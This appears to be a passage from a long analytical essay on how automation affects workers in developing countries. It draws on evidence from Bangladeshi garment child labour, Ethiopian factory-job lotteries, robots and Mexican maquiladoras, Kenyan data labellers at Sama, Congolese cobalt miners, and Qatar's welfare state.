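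The figure of 50,000 is uncertain. Factory owners used it in an October 1994 press release that blamed Harkin's bill, according to ShahidulNews, the website of the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam. Owners had a motive to give a high number when blaming the bill and a low one when buyers asked how many children they employed. Bhattacharya (1996), in *International Trade, Social Labelling and Developing Countries*, reports that officials and owners put children at 2 to 5 per cent of garment workers and campaign groups at 10 to 20 per cent. Estimates of the number of children employed ranged from 10,000 to 70,000, and if the lowest was right, factories cannot have dismissed 50,000.

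The best measurement of child labour in the industry is a 1991 survey in which 13.2 per cent of garment workers were aged 10 to 14, but nobody knew how many workers the industry had. At that share, the official 1993 count of about 290,000 workers would mean 38,000 children, and the 700,000 later claimed by the exporters' association would mean 92,000. Bhattacharya estimates 50,000 to 55,000 children for 1994–95, but he applied the 1991 share to later employment, as if there had been no dismissals.

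A joint survey of 1,821 factories in 1995 found only 10,500 children. If Bhattacharya's estimate is roughly how many would otherwise have been working there, about 40,000 had gone. The true number could be smaller, because owners may have hidden some of the children who remained, but it was probably in the tens of thousands.

UNICEF, the ILO and Bangladeshi organisations later visited some of the dismissed children. They found some crushing stones, hustling on the streets or working in prostitution, all of which UNICEF considered more dangerous and exploitative than garment work. Others had moved to unsafe workshops that paid less. Several mothers had given up their jobs to look after a dismissed child.

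The visits show that some children ended up in much worse work, but not that most did. UNICEF does not say how many children the visitors traced or how many were in each kind of work, and nobody compared them with similar children who had kept their jobs. Two thirds of the child workers in the 1991 survey had come from the countryside, so some may have gone home, where visitors were less likely to find them. UNICEF was also arguing against trade sanctions in the same report.

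Still, few of the dismissed children are likely to have gained. About 45 per cent of the child workers in the 1991 survey were illiterate, and UNICEF describes the schools open to the dismissed children as inaccessible, useless or too expensive. Most other urban jobs for children were in small unregulated businesses. Like the boys whom Owens's bottle machine replaced, these children lost their wages and did not get a place in school.

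### Schools and stipends, two years later

In July 1995 the exporters' association, UNICEF and the ILO signed an agreement to remove all workers under 14 from the factories and to hire no more. Each child would get a school place and a monthly stipend, and factories would offer the child's job to a qualified adult in the family. Owners could not dismiss more children until the joint survey was complete and the school places were ready. The association promised about a million dollars.

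By October 1996 the programme had opened 135 classrooms and enrolled just over 4,000 children, who also received health care and some training. The stipend was 300 taka a month, then about 7 dollars. Since the survey counted children who were still in the factories, most of those dismissed in 1993 probably got nothing.

The share of export factories where monitors found child labour fell from 42.5 per cent in 1995 to 4.5 per cent by 2000, according to New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry*. The partners also wanted former child workers to be able to return to the factories when they reached the legal age. In 1993 nobody had a system for tracking what happened to the children. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* describes a later phase that tested one.

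Both the import threat and the agreement took children out of garment factories, but only the agreement provided money and a school place. A garment worker who lost her job to a machine today would be closer to the children who lost theirs in 1993 because of the import threat, without that support. She would be an adult, though, and a stipend for schooling would not replace her wage.

### Factory jobs by lottery in Ethiopia

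Unlike the Bangladeshi evidence, the Ethiopian evidence includes a comparison group. In *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, Blattman and Dercon (2018) offered factory jobs to randomly chosen applicants. They approached about 300 firms and found five that were about to hire a batch of workers and were willing to choose among suitable applicants by lottery. The firms were a drinks bottler, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoe factory and a clothing factory.

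The sample was 947 people, four fifths of them women, with an average age of 22. The lottery gave 304 people a job offer. Another 285 received about $300 in cash, roughly a year's income, and five days of business training. The remaining 358 received neither and were the comparison group. The jobs paid between $1 and $1.50 a day for a 45- to 50-hour week.

A third of the people offered a job quit in the first month, and 77 per cent had quit within a year. Most left industrial work altogether. Managers found the turnover inconvenient but could easily replace the workers who left. Workers mentioned dust, chemical fumes and fainting, although the researchers thought the workplaces were well maintained and saw no coercion.

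Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, found 84 per cent of the sample again after five years. The table gives average weekly earnings in 2010 prices, when a dollar was worth 13.5 birr, and the share of people who had great difficulty with more than one everyday activity. Average earnings are low partly because many people had no work.

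| | Neither | Job offer | Cash and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings after one year | 34 birr | 37 birr | 46 birr |
| Weekly earnings after five years | 35 birr | 31 birr | 33 birr |
| Great difficulty with daily activities, one year | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| Great difficulty with daily activities, five years | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Only two differences from the comparison group were statistically significant. After one year, the people who received cash earned about a third more, and those offered a job were nearly twice as likely to have serious health problems. Both effects had disappeared after five years.

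The job offer did not raise income at either point. In a rougher, non-random comparison, factory work paid almost a quarter less than informal work such as petty trade. Factory hours were a little steadier, and people seemed to take the jobs to get through hard times. Over the five years, those who received cash spent less than half as many months in factories as the comparison group, because for a time they had a better option.

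Other economists ran a similar lottery in Ethiopia, with different firms and applicants, and found that factory jobs did raise earnings in the short run. So the result for these five firms may not hold for every Ethiopian factory, let alone for those in Bangladesh.

### How the Ethiopian results cut both ways

This gives the case for automation some support, because if a factory job leaves the average worker no richer and somewhat less healthy, she loses little when a machine takes it. The experiment also weakens one step in Zwolinski's defence of sweatshops, the claim that a worker's choice of job is strong evidence that she prefers it. Most of the applicants knew little about the work, and often learned the wage only when the firm hired them. Their decision to quit a few weeks later is probably better evidence of their preferences.

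But they could quit because they could find other work. Ethiopia's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year in this period, and most of the comparison group had found full-time informal work within a year. In the bargaining model, their outside option was already about as good as the factory wage. Most women who moved to Dhaka to sew for 99 dollars a month had much worse alternatives.

The lottery also changed the prospects of only a few hundred people while the factories stayed open, so it measures what one worker loses when she alone goes without the job. If every factory in a town closed, the laid-off workers would push down the pay for informal work, as in the last row of the bargaining table. The average also hides the losses of people who needed a factory job most because they were ill, had lost other work or had just arrived in the city.

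The cash grants cost about 450 dollars a person, including training and administration, and recipients earned about 48 dollars extra in the first year. By the fifth year, most had given up the businesses they had started. A single payment of a year's income helped for a while but did not replace a wage. Premise 4 of the advocates' argument requires a regular income, which might do better, though this experiment did not test one.

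### Ethiopia after the loss of American trade preferences

Ethiopia had hoped to become a major clothing exporter, and much of its appeal to buyers came from the African Growth and Opportunity Act, an American law that exempts many African exports from import duty. The United States withdrew this benefit from Ethiopia on 1 January 2022 because of human rights abuses in the war in the northern region of Tigray. The duty on a cotton T-shirt is normally 16.5 per cent. On the invented five-dollar shirt that would be 83 cents, more than the cost of its labour.

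PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, had already announced in November 2021 that it would close its factory at Hawassa, a large industrial park in the south. Other companies then left or cut staff, and thousands of workers, mostly young women from the countryside, lost their jobs. The war and a shortage of foreign currency were also driving companies away, so the loss of the trade benefit explains only part of the job losses.

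Hawassa's jobs were as unattractive as those in the experiment. In 2019 Paul Barrett and Dorothée Baumann-Pauly of New York University reported that starting pay was about 26 dollars a month, the lowest in any garment-exporting country, and that factories were replacing roughly their entire workforce each year. A woman who would have left within months anyway may not have lost much. But those who lost their jobs in 2022 did so at the same time as many others, while prices were rising by more than 30 per cent a year. There is little documentation of how they have fared since.

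### American robots and jobs in Mexico

Mexico provides evidence on the effects of automation itself. Since 1965 it has allowed factories called maquiladoras to import parts duty-free, assemble them and export the finished goods, mostly to the United States. By 2002 these factories employed 28 per cent of the country's manufacturing workers. An American company could instead install robots at home and assemble the goods there.

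Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, asked how many Mexican jobs this had cost between 1990 and 2015. His method resembles the one that Giuntella and colleagues used for Chinese cities, except that the robots are in another country. He measured each area's exposure by adding up the following for every industry:

share of local jobs in exports × (new American robots × American reliance on Mexico) ÷ Mexican export workers in the industry

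Suppose American car-parts makers install 20,000 robots and rely on Mexico for 15 per cent of their output, so that 3,000 of the robots compete with Mexican workers. If 100,000 people in Mexico make car parts for export, that is 0.03 robots per worker. A border town with 20 per cent of its jobs in this work has an exposure of six robots per thousand workers, and a farming district with 1 per cent has an exposure of 0.3 per thousand.

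Faber's study, like the Chinese one, counted only the growth in robots that matched their spread in other countries. Between 1990 and 2015, the share of people with a job grew by 0.43 percentage points less in an area with average exposure than it would have with none. Across Mexico, this comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs, or roughly half a per cent of national employment. Men lost more jobs than women, and machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting factories fell in the same places, which suggests that trade was the cause.

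Some American companies moved work home, and others probably never sent it to Mexico, but Faber cannot distinguish the two. He explains that the robots went to the United States instead of to the Mexican factories because installing and programming a robot can add between 40 and 150 per cent to its price, and the specialists who do this are easier to find in the United States. Adidas, one of his examples of reshoring, had already closed its Speedfactories when the paper appeared in August 2020, but his estimates do not depend on that example.

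*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) follows Mexican municipalities from 2004 to 2014. It estimates that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. The actual increase was about half a robot per thousand workers. Manufacturing jobs fell in places where robots could do the work, but total wage employment did not.

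The findings differ partly because the studies cover different periods and use different methods. Faber's study covers 25 years and starts from the pattern of jobs in 1990, before many robots existed, while Artuc and colleagues begin after Mexican firms and workers had already had time to adjust. The loss of exports is well supported, but the loss of jobs could be anything from very small to a few hundred thousand. Even if employment stayed stable, some workers may be worse off, such as a machine operator who takes a lower-paid job in a shop.

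David Atkin found that for every 25 jobs that new export factories created in Mexico between 1986 and 2000, one student left school at about 15 instead of staying for three more years. If losing export jobs, or never getting them, had the opposite effect, some teenagers may have stayed in school longer. In Bangladesh, however, garment jobs kept young girls in school.

### How robots abroad can create work

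Robots in rich countries can also increase orders from poorer ones. Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers compared trade across many countries and industries, and found that rich-country industries with more robots imported more from developing countries on average. Robots make production cheaper, so companies sell more and need more parts and materials, some of which come from abroad.

An invented example shows when this outweighs the loss. A European carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year, and the wiring in each takes ten hours to assemble by hand in Morocco, for a total of a million hours of work. Robots in Europe then take over one of the ten hours and make the cars cheaper.

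| Hours the robots take from each car | Hours left in Morocco | Growth in sales that keeps Moroccan work constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 400% |
| 10 | 0 | No growth is enough |

When automation is limited, a modest rise in sales can leave Moroccan workers with more to do. As robots take over more tasks, the increase in sales needed to make up for the lost work becomes implausibly large. Robots did only a limited range of work over the past 30 years, so evidence from that period is a poor guide to full automation.

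When Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers looked at the United States alone, more robots did not bring more imports from developing countries, which fits the Mexican results. The kind of trade probably explains the difference. Maquiladoras assemble goods for American companies, whose robots do the same work at home. A country that sells copper or hand-finished components to an automated industry is better placed, because its exports go into what the robots make.

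The evidence from other exporters is inconclusive. Faber cites work finding that robots abroad reduced manufacturing jobs in Brazil because Brazil exported fewer finished goods. Other researchers found that robots in rich countries reduced offshoring and employment across emerging economies more widely.

### Low pay instead of unemployment

Most people in poor countries who lose a factory job cannot afford to be unemployed for long, so they find other work, such as driving a rickshaw, selling vegetables or cleaning houses. Schlogl and Sumner (2018), in *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army*, therefore expect automation in developing countries to cause stagnant wages rather than mass unemployment, at least in the short to medium term.

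Schlogl and Sumner adapt a theory that the economist Arthur Lewis published in 1954. Lewis observed that poor countries have many more farm workers than their farms need. Factories can hire the spare workers for years at little more than a subsistence wage, and wages start to rise when the spare workers run out. Schlogl and Sumner add machines that can do farm and factory work. In their model, these machines act as a supply of spare labour that does not run out, so wages may never start to rise. People move into services, where machines are less capable.

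Suppose 100 street sellers each earn 100 dollars a month, and 25 laid-off factory workers join them. If customers spend no more than before, each seller now earns 80 dollars. The unemployment rate has not changed, but incomes have fallen by a fifth, even for sellers who never worked in a factory.

Schlogl and Sumner's forecast is based on theory, and their main example is inconclusive. Indonesia began replacing cash toll booths on its motorways with electronic payment, which threatened 20,000 jobs. By early 2018 the operator had reported no mass layoffs and was promising staff other posts. Schlogl and Sumner note that layoffs might still come, or that the company might hire fewer people in future.

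Retraining may not be able to keep pace, and poor governments may struggle to pay for safety nets or wage subsidies without taxing labour, which would encourage more automation. Governments could hire people in construction, schools and health care, but that would take a great deal of public money. Stagnant wages and rising inequality could strain the social contract.

### How exposed poor countries are

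Schlogl and Sumner cite a 2016 World Bank estimate that machines could in principle do two thirds of the jobs in developing countries, or about 1.8 billion. The estimate covers what is technically possible and, as the World Bank acknowledged, overstates how many of these jobs employers would find worth automating.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a significant part of each of 18,797 work tasks, given local conditions in 124 economies. The share of tasks exposed to automation in this sense ranges from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of tasks would be exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, because employers lack the machinery, digital records or connected systems.

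In every country, there are more tasks in which machines would replace people than tasks in which they would help them, although about half of exposed tasks could go either way. The imbalance is greatest in poor countries. Women are more likely than men to work in occupations where machines would replace them. These classifications are a model's judgements, not observations, but they help predict which firms use advanced technology and where people use AI at work.

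A low score offers less protection than it seems to, because a country can also lose orders to machines abroad, as Mexico did.

### Aaron Benanav's rival explanation

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav agrees that the world has too few good jobs, but blames slow economic growth more than machines. Since the 1970s, more and more countries have built factories to sell similar goods in the same markets. The excess capacity has pushed down prices and profits, companies have invested less, and no other industry has grown fast enough to take manufacturing's place. Like Schlogl and Sumner, he expects this to produce insecure and badly paid work more than open unemployment.

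His argument rests on simple arithmetic:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

If an industry's output grows by 6 per cent a year and output per worker by 4 per cent, employment grows by about 2 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2 per cent, employment shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, even though the industry's technology is improving more slowly than before. Benanav argues that this happened in the rich countries, where productivity growth in manufacturing slowed after the 1970s. If robots were the main cause of job losses, productivity growth should have accelerated.

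James Heintz's study of 35 countries between 1961 and 2008, cited by Schlogl and Sumner, is consistent with this. An extra percentage point of productivity growth reduced employment growth by 0.07 points in the 1960s and by 0.54 points in the 2000s. When markets were expanding quickly, companies could sell the extra output and had little reason to cut staff.

Bangladesh's garment exports have grown by about 5 per cent a year in dollar terms since 2013, but that growth has only kept the industry's workforce steady. The industry would have cut jobs if orders had not grown.

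Benanav's account is compatible with the studies of robots. Robots reduced employment in some Mexican areas and Chinese cities, and slow growth left fewer new jobs for the workers they displaced. If Benanav is right, slowing automation would save some jobs but would not end the shortage of jobs. He also thinks societies could guarantee everyone food, housing and care by sharing out the necessary work, without waiting for machines to do it all.

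His explanation covers the past half-century, though, and cannot rule out a faster change. If machines did all of the work, output per worker would rise without limit, and no increase in orders could keep a sewing worker employed.

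## The workers behind automation: data work in Kenya and cobalt mining in Congo

The machines that replace factory workers depend on other workers. Some people label the images used to train a robot to recognise a collar, and others mine the metals in its battery. Some critics therefore argue that automation moves exploitation into its own supply chain instead of ending it. They most often cite data workers in Kenya and cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

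### What data workers do

*Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of data work. In preparation, people supply or label the material AI learns from, for example by recording their voices or tagging objects in photographs. In verification, they check a finished product, such as whether a voice assistant understood a request. In impersonation, they secretly do what customers think the machine is doing. For example, some French shops had "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifters, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, were watching the footage and raising the alarm.

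Workers help train chatbots by reading two answers to the same question and marking the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. Other workers read abusive text and label it by type to train filters that block it. Social media companies also train automatic filters on the decisions of content moderators, who judge which posts the companies should remove.

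### How the contracts resemble the garment trade

AI companies rarely employ these workers directly. They find them through online marketplaces, where each worker is a separate contractor, or through outsourcing firms. Much like a garment supplier, an outsourcing firm has its task, quality standard and deadline set by the client, and has to pay its workers out of the agreed price. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that AI companies have copied the outsourcing patterns of consumer electronics and textiles. One French worker in their study checked a voice assistant for an American company, which used a Chinese platform. The platform had advertised the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish firm did the recruiting and an Italian one managed the daily work.

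OpenAI's contracts with the outsourcing firm Sama give some idea of how the money is divided. Sama, which had its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, employed Kenyan workers to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found that OpenAI paid Sama 12.50 dollars for each hour of work. Quartz reported that the workers received between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour, or 11 to 16 per cent of that price.

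The sewing worker's pay was 12 per cent of the price of the hypothetical five-dollar shirt, but that price included three dollars for fabric. Excluding fabric, the worker's share would be 30 per cent. Sama had no materials to buy, although it said its fee also covered managers, quality checks and premises.

A client can drop a data supplier more easily than a clothing brand can drop a factory, since data work needs little more than computers and an internet connection. Many data workers have degrees, and the work is more likely to cause them psychological harm than physical harm. Confidentiality agreements often stop them from describing the work to anyone.

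### Sama's moderators and their lawsuits

Leila Janah founded Sama, then called Samasource, in 2008. In the 2017 Vice essay on sewing robots, she described digital work as a better alternative to draining jobs. Sama advertised living wages, medical cover and mental health support, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Janah died in January 2020, before most of the complaints against the company became public.

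In 2019 Sama began moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi for the company now called Meta. Some moderators earned as little as 1.50 dollars an hour to look at killings, sexual abuse and hate speech. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that one moderator, a former university science teacher, recognised friends in the posts within a few weeks of starting. A Kenyan doctor later assessed 144 moderators and found that 81 per cent had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Those assessed were involved in a lawsuit and there was no comparison group, so the rate among all moderators may be lower.

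Daniel Motaung, a South African content moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, and Meta gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg firm. None of the Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. About 185 moderators sued, alleging that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked for Meta, OpenAI and the owner of TikTok voted to form a union.

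Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and had never employed the moderators. In June 2023 a judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the claimants. Settlement talks failed that October because the moderators thought Meta's offer was too low, DW's *Kenya* (2023) reported. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya. It also lifted the interim orders that had kept them in their jobs, according to Muthoni's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (2024).

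ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported that the moderators want 1.6 billion dollars, which is about 8.6 million each. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that the labour court was due to rule in their case and Motaung's on 12 February 2026 but postponed both rulings.

### The smart-glasses contract and Sama's liquidation

After Sama left content moderation, it concentrated on data labelling, which people generally regard as less harmful. In February 2026 its workers told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including footage of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. Meta ended a major contract with Sama within two months, and on 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. The workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

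Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating because workers had spoken to journalists. The timing fits this accusation but does not prove it. Tech-ish pointed out that neither company said whether the cancelled contract was the one for the glasses.

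*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by November Sama was closing down, selling its assets and blaming the lawsuits. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, complains that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). Sama's liquidation makes this worse, because its former workers will have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left. Their compensation may now depend on whether the court holds Meta responsible.

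The case also shows how little leverage Sama had. It relied on a few large American clients, and losing one contract put most of the 1,108 workers out of work. Meta could buy the same service elsewhere. Kenya's government was in a similar position. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has effectively sided with Meta in a separate case because it wants outsourcing jobs.

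### What surveys of data workers found

The African Content Moderators Union and a group of academics surveyed 81 data workers and mapped the companies that hire them. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 companies, ten of which have active operations, across 43 African countries. The companies' clients are mainly in North America and Europe.

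Of the 58 workers who answered a question about pay, 34 earned between 251 and 500 dollars a month and another 13 earned less. Average earnings in Kenya were 590 dollars. Contracts required 27 of 61 workers to work more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 did so in practice. Fifteen of 63 had contracts of under three months, nearly all of them at Sama, and seven had no contract. Of the 63 who listed their difficulties, 56 cited low pay and 52 feared reprisals if they complained.

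The union sent the questionnaire through its own network, and five of its officers helped write the paper. Nearly all the respondents were moderators, most had worked for Sama, and 67 no longer had a job. Satisfied workers were therefore less likely to take part, and the results don't represent data workers in general. The figures on contracts are less open to bias than the answers about stress. Pidoux and colleagues also found that the workers did not object to data work itself but wanted better conditions and recognition of their skills, much as Subash, the sample maker in Hyderabad, wanted his own tailoring shop.

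Tubaro and colleagues had far more respondents but asked about work from 2018 to 2022, before the chatbot boom. They collected 908 questionnaires in France, 294 in Madagascar and 2,428 from Spain and Latin America, and interviewed hundreds of people. Malagasy workers had offices and colleagues, and their pay was similar to that of other outsourcing jobs in the country, but employers often paid late and wages lagged behind inflation. French workers mostly did the tasks at home for extra money, and about two thirds had another job.

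Venezuelans were worst off. Their currency had collapsed, and online platforms were among the few ways to earn dollars. One platform limited them to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects, which increased the competition between them. Some solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, for 0.50 to 1.50 dollars per thousand. At ten seconds each, that comes to 18 to 54 cents an hour, close to what women earned sewing in Bangladesh in Anner's survey. French workers had other income and could do the same kind of work as a sideline, but Venezuelans had no other income and could find it hard to leave.

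### Cobalt dug by hand

Cobalt makes many lithium-ion batteries more stable, and Congo mines about three quarters of the world's supply. Large companies extract most of it with excavators. The rest comes from artisanal miners in the south-east, who dig with hammers, chisels and spades. Their numbers grew after the state mining company, Gécamines, collapsed in the 1990s. A programme funded by the World Bank cut about 10,000 of its jobs in 2003 and 2004, and many families that had lived on its wages turned to digging.

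A team of miners sinks a narrow shaft, often without supports, and digs sideways along the ore. Others, including women and children, wash and sort the rock. The miners sell it to traders, who measure its weight and cobalt content with their own scales and meters. The miners often accuse them of cheating. Refiners, most of them Chinese, buy from the traders and sell to battery makers, so phone and car brands are several contracts away from the miners.

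Amnesty International and the Congolese group Afrewatch interviewed 87 current and former miners for a 2016 report. Most had no masks or gloves, and children worked up to 12 hours a day for one or two dollars. At least 80 miners died underground between September 2014 and December 2015. In June 2019, 43 more died in a collapse on land belonging to the Swiss company Glencore.

Nobody has reliable figures for child labour in cobalt mining. UNICEF estimated in 2014 that 40,000 children worked in mines of all kinds across the region, while economists at Berkeley who surveyed households in 150 mining communities put the number there below 5,000. Families of children killed or injured in the mines sued Apple, Google, Tesla and two other companies in the United States. An appeals court rejected the case in March 2024, ruling that buying cobalt through a supply chain did not make the companies partners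 in the mining. Kenya's courts have so far been more willing than American ones to look beyond a contractor to the company that hired it.

Most estimates put the number of hand miners at 150,000 to 200,000. Analysts estimated that they produced 10 to 30 per cent of Congo's cobalt until about 2021. That share fell to a few per cent after the price collapsed, and many miners switched to copper. Demand for their work rises and falls with the market, much as it does for the dispatch workers Foxconn uses during its seasonal peak.

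### What mechanised mines did to the hand miners

Cobalt seems to suit the advocates' case well because excavators can do this work more safely, but the miners need the ore more than the companies need their labour. Congolese law restricts hand mining to special zones, and few of these zones have ore that people can reach with hand tools, because companies hold the best deposits. Many miners therefore dig on company land without permission. In mid-2019 the army cleared thousands of them from two large industrial concessions.

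In Kasulo, a district of Kolwezi, residents found cobalt under their houses in 2014 and dug it out themselves. Three years later the provincial government gave the area to a subsidiary of the Chinese refiner Huayou, which moved hundreds of households out and fenced it off. Hand miners could still work inside the fence if they sold to the company. That probably made the site safer, but having only one buyer gave the miners less leverage over the price.

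Partial automation worked better at Mutoshi, also near Kolwezi. From 2018 the mining company Chemaf let about 5,000 hand miners work in a fenced area, where excavators removed the top layer so that nobody had to dig deep tunnels. The miners had helmets and boots, and guards kept children out. The researcher Dorothée Baumann-Pauly found that the site was safer and that women there earned more. Chemaf suspended the project in 2020, when the pandemic began, and later developed Mutoshi as an industrial mine with no place for the hand miners.

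Industrial mines create jobs, though not enough for everyone who digs by hand. The British group RAID and the Congolese legal centre CAJJ reported in 2021 that contractors employed 57 per cent of the workers at five large mines, and usually paid them less than the mines paid their own staff.

### How much of this labour automation needs

Full automation would, by definition, include mining and labelling, so the objection applies only to the period before it. The advocates' best reply for that period is that the labour that goes into a machine may be tiny compared with the labour it saves.

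Cars and electronics use far more cobalt than robots do, so the abuses in Congo's mines are a weak objection to automation in particular. If 150,000 hand miners produce 15,000 tonnes a year, each digs about 100 kilograms, or a third of a kilogram per working day. A humanoid robot's battery, at about two kilowatt-hours, contains perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 kilograms of cobalt if it is a type that uses the metal. Even if hand miners dug all of it, one miner would need about a day. A robot that replaced 1.5 sewing workers for five years would save more than 2,000 days of work. Most factory robots run on mains electricity, and a growing share of batteries contain no cobalt.

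The estimate for data work depends more on assumptions. Aitu trained its sewing robot on about 100,000 hours of data. If each hour of data took ten hours to label, which is probably too high, the labelling would have taken 500 people one year. Ten thousand robots with that training could do the work of 15,000 people each year.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Hand miners of cobalt in Congo | 150,000–200,000 |
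| People who regularly get work through online platforms, including designers and programmers | 3.3 million |
| Garment workers in Bangladesh | 4 million |
| Textile, clothing and footwear workers worldwide | More than 60 million |

The platform figure is a 2021 estimate by three Oxford researchers. It leaves out employees of firms like Sama and includes many people who do no data work. According to Pidoux and colleagues, there is no official count of data workers in Africa. Still, data workers and cobalt miners together are probably far fewer than the people whose factory jobs machines could take.

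Data workers who develop trauma from watching killings have a serious complaint even if they are few, and they are not the people who escape factory work. The harm is also harder to excuse if so few workers serve so large an industry, because its clients could pay them well at little cost. Each worker cost OpenAI 12.50 dollars an hour, or 25,000 dollars for a full year of 2,000 hours. Doubling the wage of someone earning 2 dollars an hour would have added 4,000 dollars a year.

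### Demand for data work in 2026

Data work may also be temporary, because AI models can now do much of it. Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues in Zurich found in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than workers on Amazon's online labour marketplace, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since 2022 AI companies have also used models to judge other models' answers, replacing some human raters. In the bargaining model, a machine that can do this work lowers wages long before it replaces every worker.

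The evidence on demand for data work in 2026 consists mostly of news about individual contracts, which can mislead. The Canadian company Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 when its moderation contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A Spanish union claims the layoffs were retaliation against workers who had gone to court over pay discrimination. Sama also blamed lawsuits, and neither company blamed AI. Work can also move between suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out the labelling company Scale AI after Meta invested 14.3 billion dollars in it, and other firms presumably took over those tasks.

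There are clearer signs that AI companies want more specialised workers. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers and said it would hire many more specialists in subjects such as science and finance. Newer suppliers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult examples, at far higher rates than Sama paid its staff. Demand for data work may therefore be growing overall while the routine tasks that employed people in Nairobi and Caracas decline.

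This weakens Janah's proposal that digital work could replace draining jobs. A sewing worker in Dhaka is still cheaper than a robot, largely because cloth is hard for robots to handle. Labelling photographs has no such physical difficulty, and a model costs about the same to run whether it replaces a worker in Kenya or in California. A garment worker who retrained for routine data work would probably be moving to a job that will be automated sooner.

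## Qatar as a model of citizens who live on others' work

If machines can do both factory work and data work, people will need an income that does not come from wages. Barnett and colleagues offer Qatar, a gas-exporting Gulf monarchy, as an example of how that could look. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of its workforce, and citizens, the other 6 per cent, can claim most of the state's benefits. Barnett and colleagues put the minimum pension at over 5,700 dollars a month and the early retirement age at 50. They suggest that after full automation all of humanity could be in the citizens' position, with trillions of robots and digital workers in place of the migrants.

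### How gas income reaches Qatari citizens

The state company QatarEnergy sells most of the country's gas abroad, and the government spends much of the proceeds on its citizens. They pay no tax on their salaries, get free schooling, health care, water and electricity, and can apply for land and cheap housing loans. For most families the largest benefit is probably a state job. GLMM's *Qatar*, a table from a research programme on Gulf migration, shows who worked where in 2024.

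| Employer | Qataris | Non-Qataris |
|---|---|---|
| Government departments | 88,722 | 77,291 |
| State-owned companies | 15,828 | 64,274 |
| Partly state-owned companies | 11,454 | 27,727 |
| Private companies | 10,223 | 1,765,650 |
| Private households | 0 | 169,205 |

Qatari citizens do not simply live on others' work. Just over half of adult Qataris are in the workforce, and the Government Communications Office's *Ministry of Labour unveils national strategy for effective workforce 2024-2030* sets a target of 58 per cent. Qataris make up 5.7 per cent of the labour force, according to Barnett and colleagues, but only 0.6 per cent of the private-sector labour force. About 82 per cent of working Qataris are employed by the government or a company it owns outright.

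These state jobs may produce little. Bryn Barnard, who taught art in nearby Kuwait for five years, argues in the Institute of Current World Affairs' *Kuwait* that guaranteed government posts there exist mainly to pass oil money to citizens. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the case of an official who drew a salary for over ten years without turning up.

Qataris earn their pensions through decades of employment, so they are a weaker precedent than they first appear for people who have no jobs at all. The Peninsula (2022) reported that a new law set the minimum pension at 15,000 riyals a month (about 4,100 dollars), plus a housing allowance of up to 6,000 riyals. The total passes 5,700 dollars only with the largest allowance. The guaranteed minimum covers death, disability and retirement at 60 or later, according to Doha Directory's *Social Insurance Law No. 1 for 2022 will start today*.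 A citizen who wants a pension at 50 must have contributed for 25 years (Clyde & Co, *Qatar's Social Insurance Law*, 2024).

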